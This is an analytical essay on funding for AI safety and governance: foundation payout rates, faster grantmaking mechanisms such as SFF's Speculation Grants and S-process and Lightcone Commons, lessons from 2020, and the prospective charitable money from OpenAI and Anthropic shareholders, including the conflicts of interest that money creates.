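Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI grantmakers at Coefficient, says the field needs dozens of projects that don't exist yet. His examples in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) include a credible scorecard that grades AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and technology that would let companies or countries check whether others were keeping their agreements about AI. Coefficient hasn't received good applications for many of these gaps, so it looks for founders itself. Money is available, but the field needs people to start these projects and people to assess them.

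Muehlhauser doesn't price the missing projects, but grants to existing organisations give a rough idea.

| Kind of work | Example | Grant | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy research | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million over five years | $11 million |
| Public data on AI progress | Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | $23 million |
| Training | BlueDot Impact | $25.6 million over three years | $8.5 million |
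| Technical research and incident investigation | Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | $35 million |

The full budgets may be higher, since each figure is one funder's grant. Advocacy costs far less. Encode, the group that OpenAI subpoenaed, has three employees. If each costs $170,000 a year with overheads, the group costs about $500,000 a year, the same as one of Humanity AI's standard grants. An established foundation could support twenty such groups for the price of one policy research center, if twenty good ones exist.

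Other organisations besides the training program MATS have also grown fast. Epoch has a new grant more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years, and plans to roughly triple its capacity. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to technical safety, security and building the field, slightly more than in all of 2025. These groups are mostly technical, and there is much less evidence on how quickly a civil rights or labor organisation could expand its work on AI.

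People disagree about what would happen if much more money arrived. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) describes a scenario in which the money available for AI safety rises from $0.22 billion in 2025 to $6.84 billion in 2028, about 31 times as much, while the amount the field can use responsibly grows only 4.2-fold, to $0.92 billion. Around $20 billion would accumulate unspent before the field could absorb the full yearly sum in 2033. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and its estimate of how much the field can use already looks too low. Coefficient alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, two years before the scenario reaches $0.92 billion, though nobody yet knows how well grantees will spend it.

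*The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?* (Hughes-Smith, 2026) reports a similar worry about philanthropy in general from Nick Allardice, who runs the charity GiveDirectly. He fears that new money from AI could overwhelm the field because too few organisations can turn so much of it into results. At the other extreme, a post in the Center for Global Development's series *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) is titled "We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively". The series has proposed health partnerships, maternal care and vaccines. That optimism doesn't transfer to AI governance, because health programs can often buy more of something that already works, such as a vaccine, and AI governance has no equivalent.

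The shortage of people who can assess grants is easier to document. In the summer of 2026, Manifund counted 70 staff at Coefficient to handle the $1 billion it expected to give to AI safety that year, or about $14 million each. It counted two at the OpenAI Foundation to handle $250 million, or $125 million each. Muehlhauser estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year.

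A commenter on Muehlhauser's post found this hard to believe and said that five groups could each use another $10 million, including METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and Tarbell, which supports AI journalism. Muehlhauser replied that good groups can have funding gaps because they wouldn't use the money well enough to meet Coefficient's bar, because they are waiting for staff to review them, or because they want donors besides Coefficient, whose money is scarcer.

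The last reason matters most for established foundations. An organisation that depends on one donor may have to shrink if the donor changes its mind, and a testing group in that position may find it hard to look independent. Money from MacArthur or Hewlett can fix these problems in a way that more money from Coefficient cannot. Established foundations can therefore add a diversity of donors that the field lacks, even if the field as a whole becomes crowded.

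Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says donors who already have cash should spend faster, both to fill the best gaps before the new fortunes arrive and to build organisations that can use the later money. Coefficient similarly argues that, for its own grants, money today is worth more than money in two years because an organisation needs time to hire and plan. Coefficient is therefore claiming that d is high, and it has chosen to act on that claim.

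### What a higher payout would release

US foundations hold $1.8 trillion, so raising their average payout by one percentage point would release $18 billion a year. Most of it would go to other causes, but if AI governance received 1%, it would gain $180 million a year, more than Humanity AI's yearly average.

Few foundations are moving in this direction. Many treat the legal minimum payout as their normal rate. Their giving rose by 3% after inflation in 2025, according to Buchanan and Smith Arrillaga, even though a strong stock market had generally increased endowments. Smith Arrillaga and Buteau point out in *Who Holds the Keys?* (2026) that boards hold much of the power to change this.

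Foundations that refuse to spend faster usually argue that they should last forever. Klausner (2003) describes a foundation that gives $50 million in its first year, $257 million in its fiftieth, and almost $6.4 billion in total over the fifty years. That total overstates what the foundation achieves if a dollar does less good each year. If the decline is 5% a year, the fiftieth year's grants achieve only as much as $21 million would in the first.

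A higher payout also costs less than boards may suppose. Take an endowment of $1 billion that earns 7% while inflation runs at 2.5%.

| Payout | Grants in the first year | Endowment after 20 years, in today's money | Grants after 20 years, in today's money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $50 million | $905 million | $45 million |
| 6% | $60 million | $739 million | $44 million |
| 7% | $70 million | $603 million | $42 million |

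The foundation that pays out 7% gives more each year for about sixteen years, and less after that. If the main decisions about AI come within those sixteen years, the later drop in giving matters little for AI governance.

Boards also worry about falling markets, with better reason. If shares lose 30%, the $1 billion endowment shrinks to $700 million. A foundation that has promised $70 million a year must then either cut grants or spend 10% of its remaining endowment, selling investments at low prices. If it had promised $50 million a year, 5% of the original endowment, it would need to spend about 7%. AI shares now make up a large part of the American stock market, so a slump in AI could hurt endowments and AI donors at the same time.

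Some foundations choose to close. The John M. Olin Foundation, whose founder feared that later trustees would abandon his free-market views, shut in 2005. By then it had helped build conservative legal scholarship in American universities, which suggests that a temporary foundation can have a lasting influence on policy. Atlantic Philanthropies gave away about $8 billion and made its last grants in 2016, including large grants for fellowship programs meant to outlive it. The Gates Foundation plans to close by the end of 2045. Among AI funders, Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Dustin Moskovitz are approaching "a spend-down rate".

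Closing a foundation is difficult in practice because, as Reich says in the Asterisk discussion, rich donors want to be effective, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid a large staff, but can usually manage only two of these. He suggests giving through organisations such as Coefficient, which already employ experts. (Asterisk receives funding from Coefficient.) For AI governance, this would concentrate decisions even further in one organisation.

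A board that wants to keep its foundation open can raise the payout for a limited time. In the example above, paying out 7% for five years and then returning to 5% leaves the endowment about 10% smaller than if the payout had stayed at 5%. The foundation would give 40% more in the first year and about 10% less in each year after the fifth.

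## How could foundations make good grants faster?

A higher payout gives a foundation more to spend, but its grants will still take months unless it also changes how it chooses them. Several AI funders now decide within days or weeks. Most save time by letting one person approve a grant, or by working out what they want to fund before anyone applies. Established foundations could copy both methods, though the funder that has relied most on single-person approval had a troubled year in 2026.

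| Route | Size | Time to a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 each | 5 days on average |
| Falcon Fund, a small fund on Manifund's platform | Mostly $25,000 to $150,000 each | About a week |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants | Paid from personal budgets of about $400,000 | A week at the fastest, with no deadline |
| BlueDot Impact's Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 each | About 4 weeks |
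| Astralis and Macroscopic's call on middle powers | Mostly $100,000 to $2 million each | Within 8 weeks |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | About $45 million in total | About 10 weeks |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | $63.6 million in total | 23 weeks |

The times come from the funders' pages and Manifund's bulletin. The last two rows show how long each round took after applications closed, while most of the others are the funders' estimates or targets.

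### Letting one person approve a grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 people, called Speculators, recommend quick grants on their own judgement. Each typically has a budget of $400,000, though the average is nearer $500,000, according to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025). The combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the program began. The Speculators never hold the money. Each budget is a spreadsheet entry recording how far the fund plans to follow that person's advice.

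An applicant fills in the fund's full application form. Any Speculator can then back the request without asking the other Speculators, but is expected to tell them. The same application goes into the fund's next main round, where a separate group of evaluators assesses it more slowly. If the applicant receives $50,000 early and the evaluators later recommend $200,000, the applicant gets the other $150,000. If the evaluators recommend only $30,000, the applicant keeps the $50,000.

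The fund then adjusts the Speculator's budget according to what the evaluators thought of the grant:

new budget = old budget − grant + (evaluators' value of the grant × multiplier)

The evaluators compare each grant with the best use of a dollar in the whole round. A Speculator's new budget is the money left after the grant, plus the evaluators' valuation of the grant times a multiplier. The multiplier depends on how much the donor, Jaan Tallinn, wants to put back into the Speculators' budgets. In the fund's own example, a Speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant, the evaluators value it at $33,000, and the multiplier is 3, so the new budget is $249,000. If they had valued the grant at only $10,000, the new budget would have been $180,000.

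This gives Speculators a reason to choose carefully, but it rewards them for predicting what the evaluators will like. The evaluators judge within months, long before anyone knows whether policy research has changed a law. A Speculator who backs an unpopular idea that turns out well years later will already have lost budget for it.

In the 2025 round, the fast grants were mostly consistent with the slower assessment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that speculators had already sent about $6.7 million to the organisations on the final list. Only $0.59 million of this, or 9%, exceeded what the evaluators later recommended. The true share may be higher, since the list may leave out groups that the evaluators rejected. Encode, the small group that OpenAI subpoenaed, had $234,000 of its eventual $516,000 approved through fast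 grants.

Applicants also usually need a Speculation Grant to get into the main round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who have won one, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had. An applicant therefore needs to convince just one of the 40 people who award these grants, which is easier for someone who knows a few of them than for a labor lawyer who has never met any.

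### Dividing one budget among several evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main rounds use the S-process, which lets a donor use the judgement of several evaluators without requiring them to agree. The donors choose four to twelve evaluators for each round and make the final decisions, according to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.

For each application, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant has already received. The curve usually slopes downwards, because the first $100,000 may pay for a project's only researcher and the tenth $100,000 for something less important. The donor draws similar curves showing how much they value letting each evaluator direct the next dollar. Software then allocates the money in small steps. At each step, the donor's curves determine which evaluator chooses, that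 evaluator's curves determine which applicant gets the money, and the software updates the values.

Suppose a donor has $300,000 and three groups have applied for it. The donor trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally, and they take turns directing $50,000 at a time. Every curve falls in a straight line.

- Ana values the first dollar for a model-testing team at 1, falling to zero at $200,000. For a legal clinic she starts at 0.6, falling to zero at $150,000. She sees no value in a workers' group.
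- Ben starts at 0.9 for the workers' group and 0.4 for the clinic, both falling to zero at $150,000. For the testing team he starts at 0.4, falling to zero at $100,000.

| Turn | Evaluator | Testing team | Legal clinic | Workers' group | Who gets $50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ana | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | Testing team |
| 2 | Ben | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Workers' group |
| 3 | Ana | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 | Testing team |
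| 4 | Ben | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Workers' group |
| 5 | Ana | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | Legal clinic |
| 6 | Ben | 0 | 0.27 | 0.30 | Workers' group |

The workers' group ends up with $150,000, the testing team with $100,000 and the clinic with $50,000. A committee that averaged the two evaluators' opening values would rank the workers' group last.

An unusual project can therefore get money if one evaluator believes in it strongly, but so can a project that most evaluators consider useless or even harmful. In 2025 the fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. About 97% of that came from a panel of only three members, one of three panels in the round. The fund also uses a simulated evaluator whose curves average the other evaluators' curves, which favors projects with broad support. The simulated evaluator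 directed about 10% of the money in 2025 and 16% in 2026.

The S-process itself isn't fast. Applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round closed on April 22, and the fund published its recommendations on September 30. The fund ran two rounds a year until 2023 and has held one main round a year since, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. If the next round follows the same calendar, an applicant who narrowly missed the April deadline would wait about 17 months for an answer. The amounts are also hard to predict. The fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in the main round, but the total was $63.6 million.

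Lightcone Commons, launched in July 2026, is an attempt to run a similar process much more often. Its operator, Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs the discussion site LessWrong. Donors can join without promising any money. When two donors like the same project, the software helps them split the cost, so neither has to guess what the other will pay. The application form has only four required sections, and applicants can edit it after submitting, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*.

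Applications for Lightcone Commons' first round closed on August 23. By November 1, at least one recipient, the prediction site Manifold Markets, had announced its grant. Lightcone Commons aims to run a round every month. Oliver Habryka, who leads the project, said in September that he hoped to reach that pace in early 2027 and cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. The second round will close in mid-December, so rounds are not yet monthly. For urgent cases, invited "direct grantors" can approve money immediately, and the next round pays it back. The standard fee is 5% of the grants, with 2% of that going to the evaluators.

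### Small funds and open platforms

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is the simplest of these arrangements. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps with several donors' money. It has about one full-time employee and has made more than 150 grants since September of that year. If it gives the $40 million expected in 2026, it will give almost three times as much per employee as Coefficient Giving.

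Nobody can apply to the fund directly. Manifund suggests posting a proposal on its own platform and hoping that Zhang sees it. The public record of the fund's grants is also thin. Manifund estimates in its database that the fund has given $47 million, but it can trace only 9% of this to particular grants. A donor who trusts Zhang may accept that, but a board that has to explain its choices to the public probably couldn't.

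Manifund, by contrast, makes everything public. Some of the money comes from ordinary donors and some from regrantors, people who choose how to spend a budget a donor has given them. A grant can go through in days. In 2026, through November 1, Manifund moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects, an average of $42,000 each, with roughly two full-time staff.

Open competitions attract many applications. A related project called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to grant in 2026 and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received funding. A foundation that runs a quick, open competition with a small budget will reject nearly everyone who applies, so the application form should be short.

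### Deadlines for the funder and calls for founders

Unlike most calls for proposals, the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), run with Macroscopic, sets deadlines for the funders as well as the applicants. The funders expect to reply within four weeks and make a final decision within eight. The first application should take less than an hour. The call offers about $10 million for work on how countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan can help make advanced AI safe, for instance by checking whether the great powers are keeping an agreement.

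The funders can promise this because they did much of the work before the call opened. They published a list of projects they wanted and another of things they wouldn't fund, and recruited six advisers, including Yoshua Bengio. They also assessed applications as they arrived. Astralis normally accepts no unsolicited requests, so the call gave strangers a rare chance to apply. It closed on October 23, and even the last applicants should have an answer by December 18. (Humanity AI's open call published no such date.)

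However, nothing forces a funder to meet its own deadlines. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for AI safety proposals in May 2026 and had planned to decide on both that summer, but it had announced no recipients by November 1. A foundation could make its deadlines more credible by publishing the share of applicants who heard back on time.

Calls for proposals don't help when the organisation a funder wants to support doesn't exist. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, asking people to found AI safety organisations and listing the ones it would like to see. It offers money in three stages: $200,000 to $2 million to get started, $2 million to $20 million for a project that looks promising, and $20 million to $200 million or more to expand one that works. Applications have no closing date.

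Giving money in stages lets a funder act early without risking too much. Suppose it gives ten founders $500,000 each, then gives another $5 million to each of the three who do best. It spends $20 million in total, including $3.5 million on the seven projects it drops. Giving all ten founders $5.5 million at the start would have cost $55 million. If the funder had waited for a proven organisation, somebody else would have had to pay for the first year.

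Tailwind automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks. A lawyer who wants to start a group to challenge automated benefits decisions would need a different funder, and established foundations are the natural candidates because they already know many such lawyers.

### Paying grantees before they need to ask

A group with multi-year general operating support can respond to a new bill or model the same day, because it already has the money and doesn't need to send anyone a proposal. The foundation still needs months to make its first decision, but a slow process matters much less if it happens once every three years.

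Hiring and renewal may take up about eight months of a new group's grant, whether it lasts one year or three. The group would then have about four months of work to show when a one-year grant comes up for renewal, compared with about 28 months for a three-year grant.

Coefficient's three-year grant to the training organisation BlueDot Impact was for general support, which made it easier for BlueDot to change direction than a project grant tied to training courses would have. In 2026 BlueDot began making grants at scale, and by November it had given about $9 million to people and projects. In September it took over a Coefficient program that supports people changing careers. General support wasn't the only reason BlueDot could make these changes, since it has raised $71 million in all and received a separate grant for the program it took over.

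Foundations have praised this kind of grant for years without making many. *New Attitudes, Old Practices*, a 2020 study by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, found that most foundation chief executives believed in multi-year general support, but only about one grant in eight took that form. The study found no single obstacle that explained the difference. Boards may dislike giving up the yearly chance to refuse funding, and a group can develop problems in the second year of a three-year grant. A foundation can address both concerns by talking with the group every year and agreeing in advance on the few events that would stop payment, such as the founders leaving.

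### What went wrong, and how funders could prevent it

Disagreement over who could reject a grant disrupted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the round, declined to process some applications that evaluators had recommended. It didn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted in September that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions".

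The company had also asked nine outside organisations for their views on 30 to 35 disputed grants. It later said that it had wrongly described this panel in earlier messages as able to approve or veto grants, when the panel could only advise. Only four of the nine have been named. The fund could have avoided much of this by publishing its exclusions and saying who could veto a grant before it invited applications. An established foundation would need such rules even more, because its board probably has strong views about reputation.

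Three days after announcing its recommendations, the fund withdrew one for a grant to an individual researcher, citing public statements that had just come to its attention. It had also recommended funding for the same person's work in 2025. The round had lasted more than five months and the statements were public, so a slow process does not guarantee thorough checks. The researcher had already received a Speculation Grant, and the fund announced no attempt to recover it. Limiting the size of early grants reduces the money at risk from such mistakes, and searching an applicant's public statements takes less than an hour.

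Quick grants depend heavily on whom the decision-makers know. At least five of Lightcone Commons' fifteen confirmed evaluators also appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list of Speculators. Tallinn and Moskovitz give money to both. Habryka, one of the five, also helped design the Speculation Grants system and leads Lightcone Infrastructure, for which the fund recommended $1.3 million in 2025. There is no sign that he influenced that recommendation, and the fund excludes evaluators when it values grants they made as Speculators. But applicants whom this group dislikes or has never heard of have few other places to get a quick decision.

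The FTX Future Fund, which gave budgets to regrantors in 2022, is a warning about regranting without oversight. *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026) relays second-hand reports that groups of friends started acting to impress regrantors, and that one regrantor funded people they found attractive. The fund had kept its regrantors' names secret to avoid distorting people's behaviour. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, which names its own regrantors, respects the reasons for the secrecy but doubts that it worked. He also thinks the Future Fund's main errors were the good grants it failed to make.

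Young, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, wants stricter reporting of conflicts of interest. He has even suggested betting markets on whether evaluators will turn out to have hidden one. A foundation could take more ordinary steps, such as publishing every regrantor's name and grants, forbidding grants to regrantors' relatives, partners and employers, and having a staff member check a random sample of grants. To reach beyond one network, it could choose regrantors who don't know each other, such as a union researcher, a security engineer and a disability rights lawyer.

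To save time, a foundation can safely use AI to check that a form is complete, but a person should read every proposal before rejecting it. Some funders will be tempted to let AI read the proposals too, as CRANE did in a call for cybersecurity research. After a backlash, CRANE promised to look again at all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026), which probably used up any time the software had saved. Human review matters more than usual for a funder of AI governance, because some of its grantees will be campaigning for the same rule elsewhere.

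Lighter checks are worthwhile only when delay would greatly reduce a grant's value. Suppose a foundation has $1 million for 20 equal grants, and a quick review saves six months but lets three grants fail instead of one. The quick review wastes an extra $100,000, or 10% of the money. If a grant loses 15% of its value each year, the time saved is worth about 8%, so the careful review is slightly better. If it loses 30% a year, the time saved is worth about 16%, so the quick review is better. A foundation could use the quick review for comments on a draft regulation and the careful one for a new research center.

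### What 2020 showed about established foundations

The Covid pandemic is the best test of whether foundations can change quickly. In April 2020, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, the economist Tyler Cowen and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu launched Fast Grants to fund scientists studying the virus. Applicants could fill in the form in less than half an hour, and in the first round the founders promised a decision within 48 hours. The program raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants. In a survey the founders published in 2021, 64% of recipients who replied said the work would not have happened without the money. That figure may be inflated, since recipients have reason to praise their funder, but even half that share would be impressive.

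Fast Grants was a new program at a university research center, funded by technology donors, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of what established foundations will do. Its applicants were also mostly working scientists whose universities could receive the money and supervise the spending, an advantage often missing in AI governance. A new advocacy group has no university to do this, but it can use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives grants and keeps the accounts for projects without their own legal status. Many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees use one.

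Ford made a bigger change in June 2020, when it borrowed $1 billion by selling 30- and 50-year bonds so that it could raise its giving sharply without selling investments in a bad market. MacArthur, Mellon, Doris Duke and the W.K. Kellogg Foundation also promised extra money, and the five together planned to release more than $1.7 billion over the next few years. That was more than three times Humanity AI's whole pledge, and four of the five now belong to Humanity AI. When these boards believed they faced an emergency, they were willing to release much more money much sooner.

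Around 800 foundations also signed a pledge, hosted by the Council on Foundations, to remove restrictions on existing grants, make new grants as flexible as possible, and ask for less paperwork. In a 2021 Center for Effective Philanthropy survey, most foundation leaders said they were still working differently from before the pandemic and planned to keep at least some of the changes. However, the foundations were reporting on themselves, and only a year later. Simpler forms and looser restrictions seem to have lasted best, while multi-year general support changed less.

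The extra spending didn't last, and by 2026 most independent foundations described their payout as typical. Ford expects to grant about $700 million in 2027, or roughly 4% of its $18 billion endowment before running costs. Boards apparently find it easier to drop a reporting form than to give up part of the endowment every year. Faster procedures are therefore a more realistic request for AI governance than a permanently higher payout, though the bonds show that a large temporary increase is also possible.

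### Where a foundation with no AI staff could start

A foundation that starts by hiring an expert may wait a year before it makes a grant, so it would do better to take the cheap, quick steps first. The table below is for a foundation with about $194 million in assets, the median in the Center for Effective Philanthropy's 2025 AI survey. At a 5% payout, it spends $9.7 million a year, and it gives about a tenth of that, $1 million, to AI governance. The times and costs are rough estimates based on the funders described above.

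| Step | When | Time needed | Likely cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borrow expertise | Month 1 | A few weeks for paid advisers, 3 to 6 months for a fellow | $20,000 to $50,000 for advisers, about $200,000 a year for a fellow |
| Join a pooled fund | Months 2 to 4 | One board meeting | A gift of $400,000, including about $20,000 in fees |
| Delegate a small budget | Months 4 to 6 | 2 to 3 months to set up, then about 2 weeks per grant | $300,000, including 5% to 10% for administration |
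| Hire a program officer | Month 12 | About 5 months | $200,000 to $250,000 a year |

Foundations can borrow expertise through fellowships like those at Kauffman and Ford. Schmidt Sciences is offering its AI fellows $160,000 for 2027, which suggests a total cost of around $200,000 with benefits and overheads. Paid advisers are cheaper and available sooner. *Building on the Bright Spots* (Goldfarb, 2025) describes organisations that teach foundations about AI. Goldfarb's own, Opportunity AI, gives technical material to leaders from more than 90 foundations and helps several donors fund a project together. Another, Renaissance Philanthropy, builds funds around a specialist who knows the technology. Both mainly help funders who want charities to use AI, so a foundation interested in governance should also talk to people who have worked on AI laws or tested models. It should consult advisers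 from both groups, because each will tend to recommend people they know.

Joining a pooled fund lets a foundation make grants before it has any expertise of its own, and lets its staff watch others make decisions. Lightcone Commons asks only that a donor see some real chance of giving $50,000 in the coming round. A foundation more concerned with discrimination or workers' rights would fit better in a pool such as the European AI & Society Fund. Before joining any pool, a foundation should find out who runs it and who else pays into it. Packard and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation joined the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million whose other backers included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The independent nonprofit that first managed the fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing,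 and the forum, an industry body founded by those four companies, took over.

For the third step, the foundation could give three outsiders budgets of $90,000 each and let them approve grants of up to $30,000 within two weeks. It should make these grants through a public charity, since a private foundation generally needs the IRS to approve its procedures before it funds individuals for study or research. After six months, staff would review what the grantees had done and decide whether to renew each budget. A program this small doesn't need the Survival and Flourishing Fund's formula.

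These steps would disburse the first money in about four months and commit roughly $750,000 in the first year. A program officer would cost most of the remaining $250,000. A foundation this size should probably keep the advisers and spend that money on general support for one good organisation instead. Hiring an officer becomes worthwhile when the AI budget reaches several million dollars a year. At $5 million, the officer would cost at most 5% of the budget, about the same as Lightcone Commons' standard fee.

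## Can money from AI fortunes replace that of established foundations?

A foundation with no AI program could reasonably ask whether the field still needs its money. The owners of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have promised to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if most of this money never arrives, the rest could pay for more AI governance work than established foundations do now. But much of that work is meant to restrain the same two companies.

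### Where the money comes from

The largest pool of this money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns 26% of OpenAI. The company's 2025 restructuring gave the foundation the power to appoint the company's directors, so the foundation is both a charity and a controlling owner.

Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of the staff take part in a donation program. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each share that newer staff pledge. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a set baseline.

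Nan Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated the total in May 2026, before the fund existed. Her essay, *The third wave of American philanthropy*, adds up three sums:

- The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of a company worth $850 billion comes to about $220 billion.
- Anthropic was worth $900 billion, and Ransohoff assumed that its founders owned 13%. Giving away 80% of that would release about $90 billion.
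- An earlier estimate put staff donations at $20 billion to $40 billion when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. In proportion, that would be $51 billion to $103 billion at the May value. Ransohoff used $60 billion.

The total is about $370 billion. Ransohoff assumed that donors would want to spend 10% of it each year, or $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%, the yearly figure would be $111 billion, which she rounds to roughly $100 billion. Americans now give around $600 billion a year to all causes.

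In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. By December 4 the price had risen about 45%, to roughly $120, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The table updates the Anthropic figures using estimates that Canelakes reports, and leaves OpenAI at its May value.

| Source of money | Ransohoff's estimate, May 2026 ($bn) | Anthropic at $83 a share ($bn) | Anthropic at $120 a share ($bn) |
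| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Anthropic's founders | 90 | 112 | 162 |
| Anthropic's staff, with matching | 60 | 66 | 96 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | – | 70 | 102 |
| **Total** | **370** | **468** | **580** |
| 10% of the total | 37 | 47 | 58 |

Most of the increase at $83 comes from the new fund. The $112 billion figure implies that the founders own about 9% of the company, not 13%, so their pledge has grown more slowly than the company.

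### How much will arrive?

Little of the Anthropic money can move before spring 2027. Most shareholders face a lock-up of up to 180 days after the first public sale, during which they can't sell. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, though they may be able to sell some shares around halfway through. Anthropic has not announced a timetable for spending the Public Benefit Fund.

The founders could also change their minds, since Anthropic's stock market filing describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Even if they keep their word, the amount depends on the share price. At the last private price before the flotation, the same pledges were worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

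Rich people have rarely given as fast as Ransohoff assumes. Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly, quoted in Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), says the very wealthy usually give 1.2% of their assets a year. In the Asterisk discussion, Rob Reich gave a similar range of 1% to 1.5%. But these rates describe people who still own all their money, so they fit the founders better than they fit the OpenAI Foundation or staff who have already put shares into donor-advised funds. Such funds have no minimum payout, yet they pay out around a quarter of their assets in a typical year, according to Fortune (2026). Reich replies that this average hides accounts that donors leave untouched for a lifetime.

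A more cautious estimate uses a different rate for each pool. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation gives $1 billion a year, as it has promised for 2026, the founders give 1.2% of their $140 billion in shares, staff accounts pay out 20%, and the Public Benefit Fund pays nothing yet. The total is about $16 billion a year, a third of the $47 billion in the table. If staff accounts paid out only 5%, it would be $6 billion.

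Most of the money from AI fortunes will probably go to causes other than AI governance. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that global poverty, health and animal welfare groups are preparing for Anthropic money. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, points out that the 2025 cuts to American foreign aid totaled roughly $40 billion a year, so donors could spend all of Ransohoff's lower estimate on replacing the lost aid.

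Even 1% would give AI governance between $60 million and $470 million a year. By comparison, Humanity AI's ten members have together promised an average of $100 million a year for all their AI work. New donors who worry about AI would probably give governance more than 1%, so a lack of money is not the best reason for established foundations to take part.

### What the new donors have given so far

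The OpenAI Foundation has promised $1 billion (Fortune, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*, March 2026), which is less than 0.5% of its assets. Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation. It would then have to pay out at least 5% of its assets each year, or about $11 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation's best-documented grants are for AI adoption. In October 2026, it gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. One recipient, a legal aid group in California, is testing AI tools for taking on new clients. Another, a jazz workshop in Nashville, wants to make its concert archive searchable. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's tools or none. In September, the foundation announced more than $125 million for public health and biology data sets (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*).

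The grants closest to governance are harder to examine. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants, which cover biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Manifund had found no list of recipients by November 1. The team was small, with only three publicly named members, and that may explain the delay. Until the list appears, outsiders can't tell how much of the money pays for governance, or whether any of it pays people to scrutinise OpenAI.

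Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to Claude Corps, which places early-career workers in nonprofits to help them use AI. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The $40 million is corporate political spending, not philanthropy, but it is twice what MacArthur and Humanity AI's pooled fund have together announced in first-round grants.

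### Why the source of the money matters

Suppose a new liability law reduced Anthropic's share price by 10%. At $83 a share, the founders' pledge, the staff donations and the Public Benefit Fund would together lose about $25 billion, or fifty times Humanity AI's whole pledge. Even a donor who planned to spend every dollar on malaria nets would have a conflict of interest, because the law would leave less money for nets and so give the donor a reason to oppose it.

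Funding could also become unreliable. Between November 19 and 23, a fall in the share price cut the estimated value of the staff donations and the Public Benefit Fund by about $12 billion. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares fall, money for auditing AI will shrink just as the need for audits grows. This is right if a serious accident causes the fall, but if the cause is that AI has stopped improving, the need for audits may shrink too. The nonprofit in the title, Redwood Research, is less exposed to a fall in AI shares than later groups may be, since Coefficient's money still comes mainly from a Facebook fortune.

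Rivalry between the companies is another difficulty. When OpenAI subpoenaed its critics in 2025, it said it wanted to know whether one of them was working with its commercial rivals. A watchdog that depends on Anthropic money will face the same question whenever it criticises OpenAI, even if its criticism is sound.

### Is there evidence that donors influence grantees?

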